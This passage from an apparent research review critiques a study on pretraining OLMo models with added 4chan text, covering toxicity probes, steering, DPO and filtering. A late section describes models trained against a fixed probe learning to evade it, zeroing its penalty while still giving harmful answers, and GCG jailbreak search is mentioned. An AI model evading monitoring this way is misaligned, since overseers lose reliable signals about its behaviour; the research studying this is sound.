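Li and colleagues also probably misstate the model's dimensions. They give it 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and a width of 1,024, but *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 layers, 16 heads per layer and a width of 2,048 for the 1-billion-parameter model. A layer of this kind has roughly 12 × width² weights, so the layers and the vocabulary together come to about 0.9 billion weights with the OLMo paper's dimensions, but only about 0.35 billion with those that Li and colleagues state. The smaller total is the size of GPT-2 medium, which also has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. If the OLMo paper's dimensions are correct, the models have 256 heads, not 384, and each head's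 output has 128 dimensions, not 64. For a very large number of features in one head, the Welch bound would then be about 0.09 instead of 0.125, so lack of space would force even less overlap between features.

### Probes on attention heads

To see how well the models represent toxicity, Li and colleagues used 8,960 ToxiGen statements that people had rated for toxicity. They ran the statements through the models and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe on four fifths of the statements and measured its accuracy on the remaining 1,792.

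They report that, averaged over all heads, the probes were more accurate in the 25% model than in the C4-only model. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (p = 0.0002). Because ToxiGen contains almost no profanity, the higher accuracy can't be simply the result of the 25% model learning 4chan's swearwords.

An average gain of 0.9 points is small, but steering could still improve a great deal if the gain was concentrated in a few heads, because Li and colleagues steer only the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. For example, the average would be the same if 30 of the 384 heads gained 12 points and the others gained nothing. If every head gained 0.9 points, steering would hardly change. Li and colleagues' histogram shows more heads at the high end in the 25% model, which they describe as a "fatter" right tail. This suggests that the gain was concentrated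 in a few heads, but they don't report how accurate the top 30 heads were in either model.

The confidence interval is also narrower than the data justify. It seems to treat the heads as independent measurements, although they all read from the same residual stream and the researchers tested them on the same statements. If the differences have a variance of σ² and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over n heads is

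σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With ρ = 0.1, either 256 or 384 heads carry about as much information as ten independent ones, so the interval would be at least five times as wide and would include zero. Nobody has reported the actual correlation, but 0.1 isn't an extreme assumption for parts of the same network.

The reported p-value doesn't fit the interval either. The interval's width implies a standard error of 0.13, so the difference is about seven standard errors from zero, and an ordinary test would give a p-value far below 0.0002. Li and colleagues don't name their test, but it may have been a permutation test, which shuffles the data a few thousand times and can't give a p-value much lower than one divided by the number of shuffles.

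Even a correct test over heads would only show that two particular networks differ, and two networks trained on the same data also differ because they start from different random weights. The gap in average probe accuracy between the 0% and 25% models should therefore be compared with the gap between two seeds of the same mixture. If two C4-only models can differ by a point, the result means little. Li and colleagues trained the second seeds, so they could have checked this, but they report only one comparison.

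### Words near the toxicity direction

In a further test, Li and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream of each layer, using Jigsaw's labelled comments. For the most accurate layer in each model, they listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors were closest to the probe's direction. About 6 of the 50 tokens were toxic for the C4-only model and about 11 for the 25% model.

The lists are less clear-cut than these counts suggest. Most of the entries in both are harmless words or fragments, such as "osc", "sortie", "oly" and "helm". The C4-only list includes "fool", "hate" and "negro", and the other includes "stupid", "mock" and "Dick". Li and colleagues don't mark which tokens they counted. Reaching 11 seems to require counting words that are merely negative, such as "worse" and "prison", or the group names "Jew" and "Jews".

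The difference between 6 and 11 out of 50 is also weak evidence, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about three times in ten if the tokens were independent draws. By comparison, the words closest to Lee and colleagues' probe in GPT-2 medium were mostly obscenities and crude insults. The choice of layer may explain part of this contrast. Lee and colleagues used the last layer, whose activations the model compares directly with the output vectors. The most accurate layer in Li and colleagues' models could be an earlier one, where the nearest tokens are less predictive of what the model will write.

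Both lists include group names, with "Gay" in the first and "Jew" and "Jews" in the second. This fits the concern that a toxicity direction can overlap with the directions for minorities, but it doesn't show that 4chan text increased the overlap. The names could also come from the probe's training data, since abusive comments in Jigsaw's collections often mention minorities.

### Recognising toxicity when asked

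A probe shows only that information about toxicity is present in the activations. To test whether the models could use it, Li and colleagues gave each one four worked examples with "yes" or "no" answers, then asked it whether ToxiGen statements were toxic. They counted a statement as toxic if humans rated it above 2.5 out of 5, a lower threshold than the 3 that ToxiGen's creators used. The models became more accurate as the share of 4chan text grew, all the way to 25%.

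This result is the clearest sign that the added text taught the models something about toxicity, because it covers all six mixtures and involves the models' own answers. However, steering worked best at 10% toxic text and less well above that, so a model that recognises toxicity better isn't always easier to steer away from it.

General ability hardly changed. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and average accuracy over eight tests of common sense and reading. It also gives a separate result for one of the eight, BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about short passages.

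| Share of 4chan text | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, same number of training tokens | 31.2 | 31.5 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 32.8 | 31.4 |
| Average of eight tests | 52 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 51 |
| BoolQ | 58 | 56 | 50 | 54 | 57 | 55 |

The MMLU comparison uses checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens, so the models with more 4chan text had seen less C4. It is mildly surprising that they did no worse, and Li and colleagues suggest that the linguistic variety of the posts may help. But the models show no such gain on the eight other tests, and their MMLU scores span only 1.6 points.

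The MMLU scores also look high for models of this size. Guessing gives 25%, and Groeneveld and colleagues report 28.3% for the base version of OLMo 7B, which has seven times as many parameters and saw about 100 times as much text. They tested it without worked examples, and a different test format could explain the gap. The smaller models' scores are still so close to guessing that they can reveal only large losses of ability.

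BoolQ scores varied by 8 points with no clear pattern, and the lowest was for the 10% mixture. Small models can be erratic on yes/no questions, which the toxicity test also used. The steady rise in toxicity test scores over six mixtures is unlikely to be pure noise. Counting missed toxic statements and false alarms separately would show whether the models had learned to tell toxic statements from non-toxic ones or had partly just changed how often they answered "yes".

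### Why an accurate probe doesn't imply less overlap

Li and colleagues write in the published abstract that toxicity has a "less entangled linear representation as the proportion of toxic data increases". In a summary for lay readers, they refer to "clearer representations". The second description fits their evidence better, because the probes measure how accurately a linear boundary can separate the activations of toxic and non-toxic statements.

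Separability depends on the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within each one, while entanglement depends only on the angle between the toxicity direction and the directions of other features. One can therefore improve while the other gets worse. In the earlier example, the model added (2, 0) for toxicity and multiples of (1, 1) for informality. The best probe was 84% accurate, and the two directions had a cosine of 0.71.

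Suppose that more toxic text in training leads the model to add (4, 1) for toxicity instead, and nothing else changes. The groups are now further apart, and the best probe is about 94% accurate. But the new direction is closer to informality, with a cosine of

(4 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√17 × √2) = 0.86

The probe has become more accurate, but toxicity has also become more entangled with other features. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would draw the wrong conclusion about the side effects of steering. A probe can also be inaccurate because of noise along the toxicity direction, even when that direction is perpendicular to another feature's direction.

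This matters in practice because abusive forum text is usually also informal. A model that learns about toxicity mainly from 4chan could represent it more strongly and also tie it more closely to the forum's style. All else being equal, less overlap would normally make a probe more accurate, so the results are compatible with Li and colleagues' explanation. They are also compatible with a stronger signal, less noise, or a model that is better at processing informal text.

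*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models learned to tell individual concepts apart when the training data had about 25% of the full diversity of concepts. Their representations became strongly linear, with cosines below 0.1 between concept directions, only at 75% to 100%. If toxicity behaves the same way, probes could become accurate long before the overlap between concept directions disappears. The variety of settings in which toxic text occurs might then matter more than the amount, and posts from a single board offer limited variety.

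Researchers can measure the angles directly. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) took the differences between representations of images that varied in one concept, and compared these differences within and across concepts. In pretrained models, the average cosine similarity was around 0.53 to 0.55 for the same concept and 0.09 to 0.12 for different concepts. In a model with random weights, it was 0.32 for different concepts. This baseline matters because a cosine of 0.2 between different concepts would look like considerable overlap to someone who expected zero, but it would be less overlap than in the untrained model.

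The same method would work for the OLMo models. The test proposed earlier for group names could also include directions for informality, politics or French. It would then show whether toxicity overlapped less with a fixed list of features as the share of 4chan text rose. Each training run can stretch the activation space differently, so the researcher should also check whether the cosines between pairs of features unrelated to toxicity changed by the same amount.

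### What else the 4chan text added

Even if the difference in probe accuracy is real, the toxicity of the added text may not have caused it, because the 25% model differed from the C4-only model in several other ways.

The model trained with added toxic data saw 28% more text than the C4-only model. Longer training may improve how a model represents every feature, including toxicity. Li and colleagues compared MMLU scores at equal numbers of tokens, but they don't report the same check for the probes. Training a C4-only model on 25.7 billion tokens would show how much of the gain comes from longer training alone.

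The added 4chan posts were informal as well as toxic. C4's filters remove much casual writing, while /pol/ consists largely of short replies, and ToxiGen's statements are also short. A model that has read millions of short opinions might process them better whether or not those opinions were abusive. Researchers could test this by replacing the 4chan posts with 5.6 billion tokens of polite forum text. If the probes improved as much, the style of the text would explain the gain. If they improved less, the rest of the gain could be due to toxicity or to the subjects people discuss on /pol/.

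These subjects overlap with ToxiGen's. Papasavva and colleagues found that 12.5% of posts name a nationality or a religious or political group, and ToxiGen consists entirely of statements about groups of people. The 25% model could therefore have learned more about the groups, which might help a probe classify statements about them. A suitable control dataset would mention the same groups about as often, but without abuse.

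Rewritten 4chan posts could control for style and subject together. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) took pairs of messages from 100,000 /pol/ discussions in Papasavva and colleagues' archive and used a language model to remove their toxicity while keeping useful information. The rewritten set scored much lower on Perspective than the originals, and lower even than conversations the language model had invented. If toxicity probes were less accurate on a model trained on the rewritten posts than on one trained on the originals, toxicity would be the likely reason. The control would be imperfect because rewriting also removes slang and gives all the posts the language model's own style. The rewritten set would also have to be much larger, since it covers only about 200,000 of the archive's 134.5 million posts.

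A study of bias shows why such a control is useful. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on a corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences reduced bias significantly and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences from the original corpus instead harmed performance equally but reduced bias less. The researchers could therefore attribute the loss of performance to the smaller corpus and the additional reduction in bias to the removal of toxic text. Li and colleagues' experiment has no equivalent comparison, so it can't separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of additional text.

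Two further checks would need no new training. One is to probe the existing models for features unrelated to toxicity, such as whether a text is about sport. If those probes also gained a point, the 25% model would have better representations in general, not just a better concept of toxicity. The other is to report the toxicity probes' accuracy for the intermediate mixtures. If accuracy peaked at 10%, where steering works best, that would support the idea that a better representation makes steering easier. If it kept rising to 25%, the decline in steering after 10% would need another explanation.

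### Larger models and replications

Li and colleagues call their work a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data, which is too strong a claim for one series of models at a single size. As of October 2026, more than a year after publication, nobody seems to have independently replicated the pretraining experiment or repeated it with larger models. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since twelve runs of 12 hours on 16 chips take about 2,300 chip-hours, and each additional run takes fewer than 200.

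The closest later experiments varied factors other than the amount of toxic text in the training data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety data entered the training of models with 1.7 billion parameters, and probed their final layer for safe and unsafe content. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models spanning two orders of magnitude in scale, and found that filtering became more effective with scale. The filtered models could still be aligned on medical topics. This is some evidence against the idea that a model must see plenty of a kind of text before post-training can shape how it handles that kind, although the study tested medical rather than toxic text, and aligned the models through further training rather than steering.

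Larger models may also develop a usable direction without any added toxic text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed the directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B. These directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. They kept changing in geometry and meaning through the rest of pretraining, so the data could still affect how well they are separated from other features. However, Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't vary the data mixture, and an evil character isn't the same as rude language.

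The benefit of adding 4chan text at larger scale depends largely on whether a model needs a certain share of toxic text or a certain number of toxic examples. Suppose one document in a thousand is toxic in a filtered corpus. The official 1-billion-parameter OLMo trained on 2 trillion tokens, so a run of that length on filtered text would include about 2 billion tokens of toxic documents. Li and colleagues' 10% model saw about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan text, of which perhaps 0.8 billion came from toxic posts. If the number of examples matters most, as it did for the factual relations that Merullo and colleagues studied, the 2-trillion-token run would already include enough, and adding 4chan text would help little. If the share matters most, as in the pentagon experiment, the toxicity direction would still overlap with other features however long the training lasted.

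Using C4 as the baseline may also overstate how useful added toxic text is in practice. Dolma, the corpus behind the original OLMo models, contains about 80 billion tokens from Reddit, or 3% of the total, and some of this is probably hostile even after filtering. A developer who uses such a corpus therefore starts with more informal and abusive text than C4 contains. Training the C4-only model well beyond 20 billion tokens and probing it at regular intervals would show whether toxicity becomes easier to detect as the number of toxic examples grows but their share of the data stays the same.

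## Whether the changed representation makes toxicity easier to suppress

A model pretrained on 4chan posts writes more toxic text, so a better representation of toxicity is useful only if developers can then suppress that behaviour more easily. Li and colleagues tested steering, prompting, supervised fine-tuning and DPO on their OLMo models. After steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan text was much less toxic than the C4-only model on ToxiGen. On RealToxicityPrompts, it had little or no advantage when the two models were compared at the same increase in cross-entropy loss. After DPO, it had a large advantage on both benchmarks. It is unclear why the 4chan data helped, because steering damaged this model's predictions more than we would expect if toxicity were less entangled.

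### How inference-time intervention works

The steering method comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), in which some of the same researchers made the model LLaMA 7B answer questions more truthfully. Applied to toxicity, it has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on each attention head, as in the probing experiment on the OLMo models, and keep the heads with the most accurate probes.
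2. For each of these heads, choose a direction θ of length one that points towards toxicity, and measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it.
3. While the model writes, shift the output of each selected head at every token:

new output = old output − α × σ × θ

Li and colleagues always steered 30 heads and used the same strength α for all of them, set to 4 (weak), 8 (medium) or 12 (strong). The shift doesn't depend on the text, so developers can build it into the model's weights without adding computation.

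The choice of θ affects how well steering works. In LLaMA 7B, a combined score for truthful and informative answers was 30.5% without steering. It rose to 34.8% when Li, Patel and colleagues used the probes' weights as directions, and to 42.3% when they used differences of means. This fits the earlier toy example, in which the probe's weights detected toxicity well but the difference of means removed it more cleanly. The score was only 35.4% when they steered all the heads, so selecting heads also helped. Li and colleagues don't state which kind of direction they used for the OLMo models.

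A more accurate probe should pick out heads that track toxicity more closely, so steering them with the same strength should remove more of it. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaces linear probes with small neural networks for this reason, although CausalDetox found that probe accuracy is an imperfect guide to which heads to steer. Lower entanglement should reduce the side effects of steering, so the loss on ordinary text should rise less.

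However, the same strength shifts the output by different amounts in different models, because σ differs between them. Suppose toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common, and their readings along θ have a standard deviation of 1 within each group and means 2 apart. Over both groups together, σ is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, and a strength of 4 shifts the output by 5.7. If the means are 4 apart, σ is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, and the same strength shifts the output by 8.9. The shift is therefore larger in a model that separates toxic text more clearly, which is a reason to compare models at strengths that have equal side effects.

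### Steering the OLMo models

Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and scored the models' continuations with Perspective on a scale from 0 to 100. They used the loss on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, to measure how much steering worsened the models' predictions of ordinary text. The table compares the C4-only model with the 10% model.

| Steering | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% |
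|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, toxicity rose with the share of 4chan text, up to 20%. With steering, it fell until the share reached 10% and then rose, but toxicity stayed below the C4-only model's level.

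At every steering strength, the 10% model had lower toxicity than the C4-only model on both benchmarks, but it also had a higher loss. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, equivalent to a perplexity of about 25, compared with 14 before steering. The model was therefore badly impaired when it scored 2.63 on ToxiGen.

On ToxiGen, the 10% model was also clearly less toxic than the C4-only model at a similar loss. Medium steering reduced its toxicity to 8.19 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering reduced the C4-only model's toxicity to 19.82 at a loss of 2.88. Even with weak steering, the 10% model was less toxic than the C4-only model was at any steering strength.

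On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model no longer has an advantage at that loss, scoring 14.28 against 13.33 for the C4-only model. It keeps an advantage only under light steering, where it scored 20.09 at a loss of 2.65, while the C4-only model scored 20.41 at a loss of 2.72. Interpolating between the C4-only model's settings gives a score of about 24 at a loss of 2.65, so the 10% model's advantage there is around 4 points.

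The results may differ between the benchmarks partly because Li and colleagues trained their head probes on ToxiGen. They don't state whether they also took the steering directions from those probes. If they did, the ToxiGen test uses the same kind of text that produced the directions. The 4chan posts also discuss many of the groups that ToxiGen covers. RealToxicityPrompts is therefore the better test of whether the benefit carries over to toxicity in general.

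The loss also doesn't capture some of the damage that steering can do, because it measures how well the steered model predicts human-written text, not whether the model's own continuations are fluent or relevant. Li and colleagues tested exam accuracy only on the unsteered models. Their tests therefore do not fully support their claim to have reduced toxicity "without harming downstream performance."

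Strong steering also lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful answers. The rate fell to 46% in the C4-only model and 38.5% in the 10% model, but 200 prompts are too few to tell whether this difference is real.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and DPO

Li and colleagues also prompted the models to be respectful and unbiased. In the C4-only model, this lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.40 to 32.12 but hardly changed the RealToxicityPrompts score (31.15 to 31.00). In the 10% model, the ToxiGen score fell from 49.50 to 29.07 and the RealToxicityPrompts score from 46.08 to 24.84. With this prompt, the 10% model scored lower than the C4-only model on both benchmarks, and its loss didn't rise.

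With the instruction, the 10% model scored 6 points lower than the C4-only model on RealToxicityPrompts. Perhaps having seen 4chan text as a contrast helps a model infer from a formal prompt that abuse is unlikely to follow. A simpler explanation is that the instruction sounds nothing like a 4chan post, so the model continues in the style of its other training text, but that would only return it to about the C4-only model's level.

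Prompting is generally an unreliable way to suppress toxicity. When Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues told four newer models to continue RealToxicityPrompts in a non-toxic way, the share of toxic continuations rose in three of them (*End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, 2025).

Li and colleagues used general instruction data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences between answers. Neither dataset was specifically about toxicity.

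| Share of 4chan text | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | 39.27 | 38.40 | 37.62 | 37.45 | 38.20 |
| Fine-tuning, RealToxicityPrompts | 28.00 | 26.21 | 25.78 | 25.81 | 26.39 |
| Fine-tuning, loss | 2.68 | 2.69 | 2.71 | 2.73 | 2.75 |
| DPO, ToxiGen | 38.86 | 33.91 | 27.45 | 26.88 | 29.34 |
| DPO, RealToxicityPrompts | 29.67 | 19.85 | 13.02 | 13.19 | 15.97 |
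| DPO, loss | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.73 | 2.74 | 2.75 |

Before fine-tuning, the 10% model scored 15 points higher for toxicity than the C4-only model on RealToxicityPrompts. After fine-tuning, it was about 2 points less toxic than the C4-only model, so ordinary instruction data was enough to remove all the toxicity that the 4chan posts had added.

DPO produced a much larger gap. The 10% model scored 11 points lower than the C4-only model on ToxiGen and 17 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts, at almost the same loss. I find this the most convincing result in the paper, because the gap is large on both benchmarks and DPO uses neither the probes nor a steering direction. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10% model with DPO was also about as non-toxic as the C4-only model with strong steering, and its loss was lower (2.73 versus 2.88).

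Oddly, though, the C4-only model scored slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. If DPO suppresses toxicity by shifting activations away from toxic vectors, as Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2, the activations may be easier to shift in a model with more distinct toxic vectors. Nobody has tested this in these models. Li and colleagues also give no error bars for the fine-tuning and DPO results, so we can't tell how much those results vary between training runs.

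### Why the benefit peaks near 10%

Steered toxicity depends on how toxic the model was to begin with and on how much of that toxicity steering removes:

steered score = unsteered score × (1 − fraction removed)

On ToxiGen, medium steering removed 32% of the toxicity of the model trained only on C4 and 83% of the toxicity of the model trained with 10% 4chan text. This fraction can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off, while the unsteered score keeps rising with more 4chan text. A model trained with a larger share of 4chan text could therefore have a higher steered score even if steering removed a larger fraction of its toxicity. For example, if it scored 60 without steering and steering removed 85%, its steered score would be 9.0, compared with 8.19 for the 10% model.

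This explanation also fits fine-tuning and DPO, whose lowest scores occur at 10% or 15%. Toxicity might also spread over more than 30 heads as the model trains on more toxic data, so that steering a fixed 30 heads misses a growing share of it. That could add to the rebound under steering, but it is specific to steering and can't explain the rebound under DPO.

More 4chan text could also make the representation itself worse by tying toxicity more closely to slang and the names of minorities. Li and colleagues suggest that too much toxic data can reduce steerability, but they don't test a mechanism.

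The exact position of the minimum is uncertain because Li and colleagues tested shares in steps of 5 points, and for DPO the scores at 10% and 15% differ by less than a point. They also picked the 10% model because it had the lowest steered toxicity, and used the same results to compare it with the C4-only model. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate its advantage, although chance is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those on ToxiGen. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment, since it probably depends on model size and training data.

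### Better geometry or more toxicity to suppress

The 10% model had more toxic behaviour to suppress, so some of the larger drop in its score is to be expected. The toxicity that 4chan adds may also be unusually easy to remove, because it is often explicit. In their small GPT-2 replication, Surana and colleagues used a method that reweights the model's next-token probabilities. It eliminated toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, but some remained on ToxiGen's subtler prompts.

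But removing only the toxicity that the 4chan posts added would bring the 10% model back to the C4-only model's level. Its toxicity fell well below that level on ToxiGen with steering and on both benchmarks with DPO. The added posts must therefore also have made it easier to suppress toxicity that the model would have learned from C4 anyway.

The losses are evidence against one possible reason, lower entanglement. If the toxicity direction overlapped less with other features in the 10% model, the same steering should have raised the loss less than in the C4-only model. Instead, medium steering raised it by 0.23 in the 10% model and 0.12 in the C4-only model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61 and 0.28, respectively.

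The size of the push may explain the discrepancy. If the loss is close to flat around the original activations, then for a small shift

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × shift²

where the curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards along the direction of the shift. In the C4-only model, the loss rose by 0.03, 0.12 and 0.28 at strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which closely follows 0.0019 × α². At a strength of 12, the cost in the 10% model was 2.2 times as high. Shifts 1.5 times as long would be enough to cause this, and σ could easily be that much larger in the 10% model. Li and colleagues don't report σ, so the losses can't tell us whether entanglement went up or down.

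A clearer toxicity signal would explain why steering works better after training on 4chan, even if the toxicity direction overlaps with other features as much as before. Before this training, the model might represent toxicity weakly across many attention heads. Training on the posts could strengthen that representation and concentrate it in a few heads, where a single steering intervention would remove most of it. The "fatter" right tail of probe accuracies fits this explanation.

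The lower scores on ToxiGen could also come from the model avoiding the group in the prompt. If training on 4chan moved the toxicity direction closer to the directions for group names, steering against toxicity would also make the model change the subject. Perspective is biased against mentions of minorities, so the scores would fall and the steering would seem more effective than it was. Counting how often the steered continuations still mention the group would show whether this happened.

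Two experiments could narrow the explanations. Researchers could shift both models by the same distance along the toxicity direction and along random directions. If both kinds of shift affected the 10% model more, it would simply be more fragile. They could also fine-tune the C4-only model on 4chan posts until it was as toxic as the 10% model, then steer it. If it became equally easy to steer, developers could get the benefit without adding toxic text to the pretraining data.

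### When steering works in other models

Toxicity steering also works in models that nobody deliberately trained on 4chan, but its effect varies widely. Rodríguez and colleagues applied inference-time intervention to four models, using only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic comments to find the directions. The share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts fell by 71% in Gemma 2 2B, from 4.0% to 1.2%, but by only 24% in Qwen 7B, from 3.9% to 3.0%. MMLU accuracy hardly changed in either model. The gap between these two models is about as large as some of the gaps between the C4-only and 10% models, and it may be unrelated to toxic training data.

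The choice of layer can determine whether steering works. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference of means to the residual stream. Steering only the middle layer had almost no effect on toxicity. Steering every layer of DeepSeek 7B reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.3% to 0.07% because the model stopped writing sensible text. Its perplexity rose above 1,000, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 23%, slightly below guessing.

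Steering many layers is difficult because each shift changes the inputs to later layers, while researchers usually compute all the shifts from an unsteered model. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore trained the adjustments for all layers together. Their method, LinEAS, rescales and shifts each activation so that, at every layer, the activations for toxic texts resemble those for non-toxic ones. It cut toxicity in Gemma 2 2B to 0.7% while lowering MMLU accuracy by less than a point, and it depended less on the choice of layer. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports a larger reduction in the same model, by a factor of up to 8.2. Its method computes the steering vectors with the kind of controller engineers use to regulate machines. Improvements like these need no change to the pretraining data, so they reduce the practical value of adding 4chan posts.

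Strength is another source of failure. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, argue that a fixed strength pushes too hard on some inputs and not hard enough on others. They compute it from the current activation h instead:

strength = c · h + b

where they learn c and b from as few as ten examples of the desired behaviour. This beat a fixed strength in nearly every combination of four models and 11 tasks, though none of the tasks was to write less toxic text.

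Varying the strength of the push could make entanglement with other features less of a problem. Li and colleagues measured the loss while pushing at every token of ordinary web text, most of which is harmless. A method that pushed only when the text was turning toxic would avoid much of the increase in loss. However, Hsu and colleagues also tested an earlier method that scales a fixed push by a probe's output, and it did no better than ordinary steering.

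Steering sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) argues that sharp curvature of the loss along certain directions in activation space causes these reversals and makes steering sensitive to layer and strength. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering vectors for other behaviours partly align with the refusal direction, so using them can change how easily attackers get harmful answers.

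There are also alternatives to steering. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) compares detoxification methods on GPT-2 Large, using the 1,199 most provocative prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. It uses a larger model to measure the perplexity of GPT-2 Large's continuations, which is closer to what a reader would notice than the loss on web pages.

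| Method | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 4.13 |
| Toxification Reversal (steering) | 0.271 | 6.63 |
| DeStein (steering) | 0.087 | 8.72 |
| RAD, strongest setting | 0.102 | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.122 | 5.53 |

DeStein reduced toxicity the most but doubled the perplexity. RAD, which uses a separate scoring model to make toxic next tokens less likely, reduced toxicity almost as much, with lower perplexity. Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt, scores the resulting continuations, and adjusts those numbers to lower toxicity. It used Perspective for the scoring, which gave it an advantage when Perspective also scored the results, although it did well with another classifier too. TIDE takes up to 9 seconds per prompt, compared with about 1 second for RAD. Neither RAD nor TIDE needs the model to have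 a clean toxicity direction, so developers who use them may gain little from a cleaner one.

### Training against toxicity probes

Probes can also guide changes to a model's weights. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) sampled five replies from Gemma 3 1B to each of 10,000 toxic comments. They scored the replies for toxicity with a probe on one layer, then used DPO to make the model prefer the lowest-scoring reply to the highest-scoring one. The share of toxic replies to new comments fell from 23% to 14%. It fell to 11% when they used a text classifier instead of the probe to choose the replies.

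The difference between 14% and 11% is only three replies, since the test used 100 comments, and it comes from one training run. The classifier also had an advantage, because it supplied the labels for the probe and judged the final replies. Wehner and Fritz didn't expect the probe to outperform the classifier. They chose toxicity as a convenient test for a method that would be more useful against behaviours that are hard to detect in the text, such as deception.

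A model trained against a probe may learn to evade it without changing its behavior. This didn't happen with DPO. After DPO with the probe, a newly trained probe ranked a toxic reply above a non-toxic one 93% of the time, compared with 77% after DPO with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz also added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss as a penalty while fine-tuning the model on toxic comments. Fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it.

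The difference probably arises because DPO uses the probe only to choose the preferred text, so training has to change what the model writes. A penalty in the loss acts directly on the activations, so training can reduce it by moving them across the probe's boundary without changing the text the model generates.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found clear evidence of this evasion for harmful requests. With a fixed probe, the penalty dropped to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Updating the probe after every training step made harmful answers much rarer, and the models kept at least 95% of their general ability. On Mistral 7B, this method balanced safety and ability better than steering at every amount of training data. It also did better than DPO, except with 5,000 pairs of examples, where the two were about equal. New probes could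 still detect harmfulness almost as well after this training as before it.

The resulting models rarely refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish. Many other answers were garbled. A probe can push a model away from harmful or toxic text, but it doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

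## What filtering, labelling and rewriting toxic data do instead

Li and colleagues added raw 4chan posts to the training text, which made toxicity more common. Developers can also remove toxic documents, rewrite them, or keep them and label them as toxic. In terms of the toy networks, filtering makes the toxicity feature rarer, rewriting changes which other features it occurs with, and labelling makes recognising toxicity more useful for predicting the text. Most researchers who tested these options measured what the models wrote, not their activations. Several studied harmful requests instead of rude language, so their results apply only partly to toxicity.

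### Filtering by toxicity score

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of toxicity filters. They scored documents with Perspective, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. They used the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, and a version of C4 without its usual word-list filter. They also tested that filter.

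To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested it on new ones. The recognition scores in the table are the percentage of pairs in which a model ranks the toxic text above the non-toxic one, so guessing gives 50. DynaHate is a collection of hateful and harmless statements designed to be hard for classifiers. The last two columns give the percentage of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

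| Removed from C4 | Data kept | Recognition, ToxiGen | Recognition, DynaHate (round 4) | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | 91.4 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 49.6 |
| Nothing | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 41.8 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | 90.6 | 83.9 | 81.1 | 40.3 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 82.8 | 71.3 | 34.8 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 90.5 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 30.0 |
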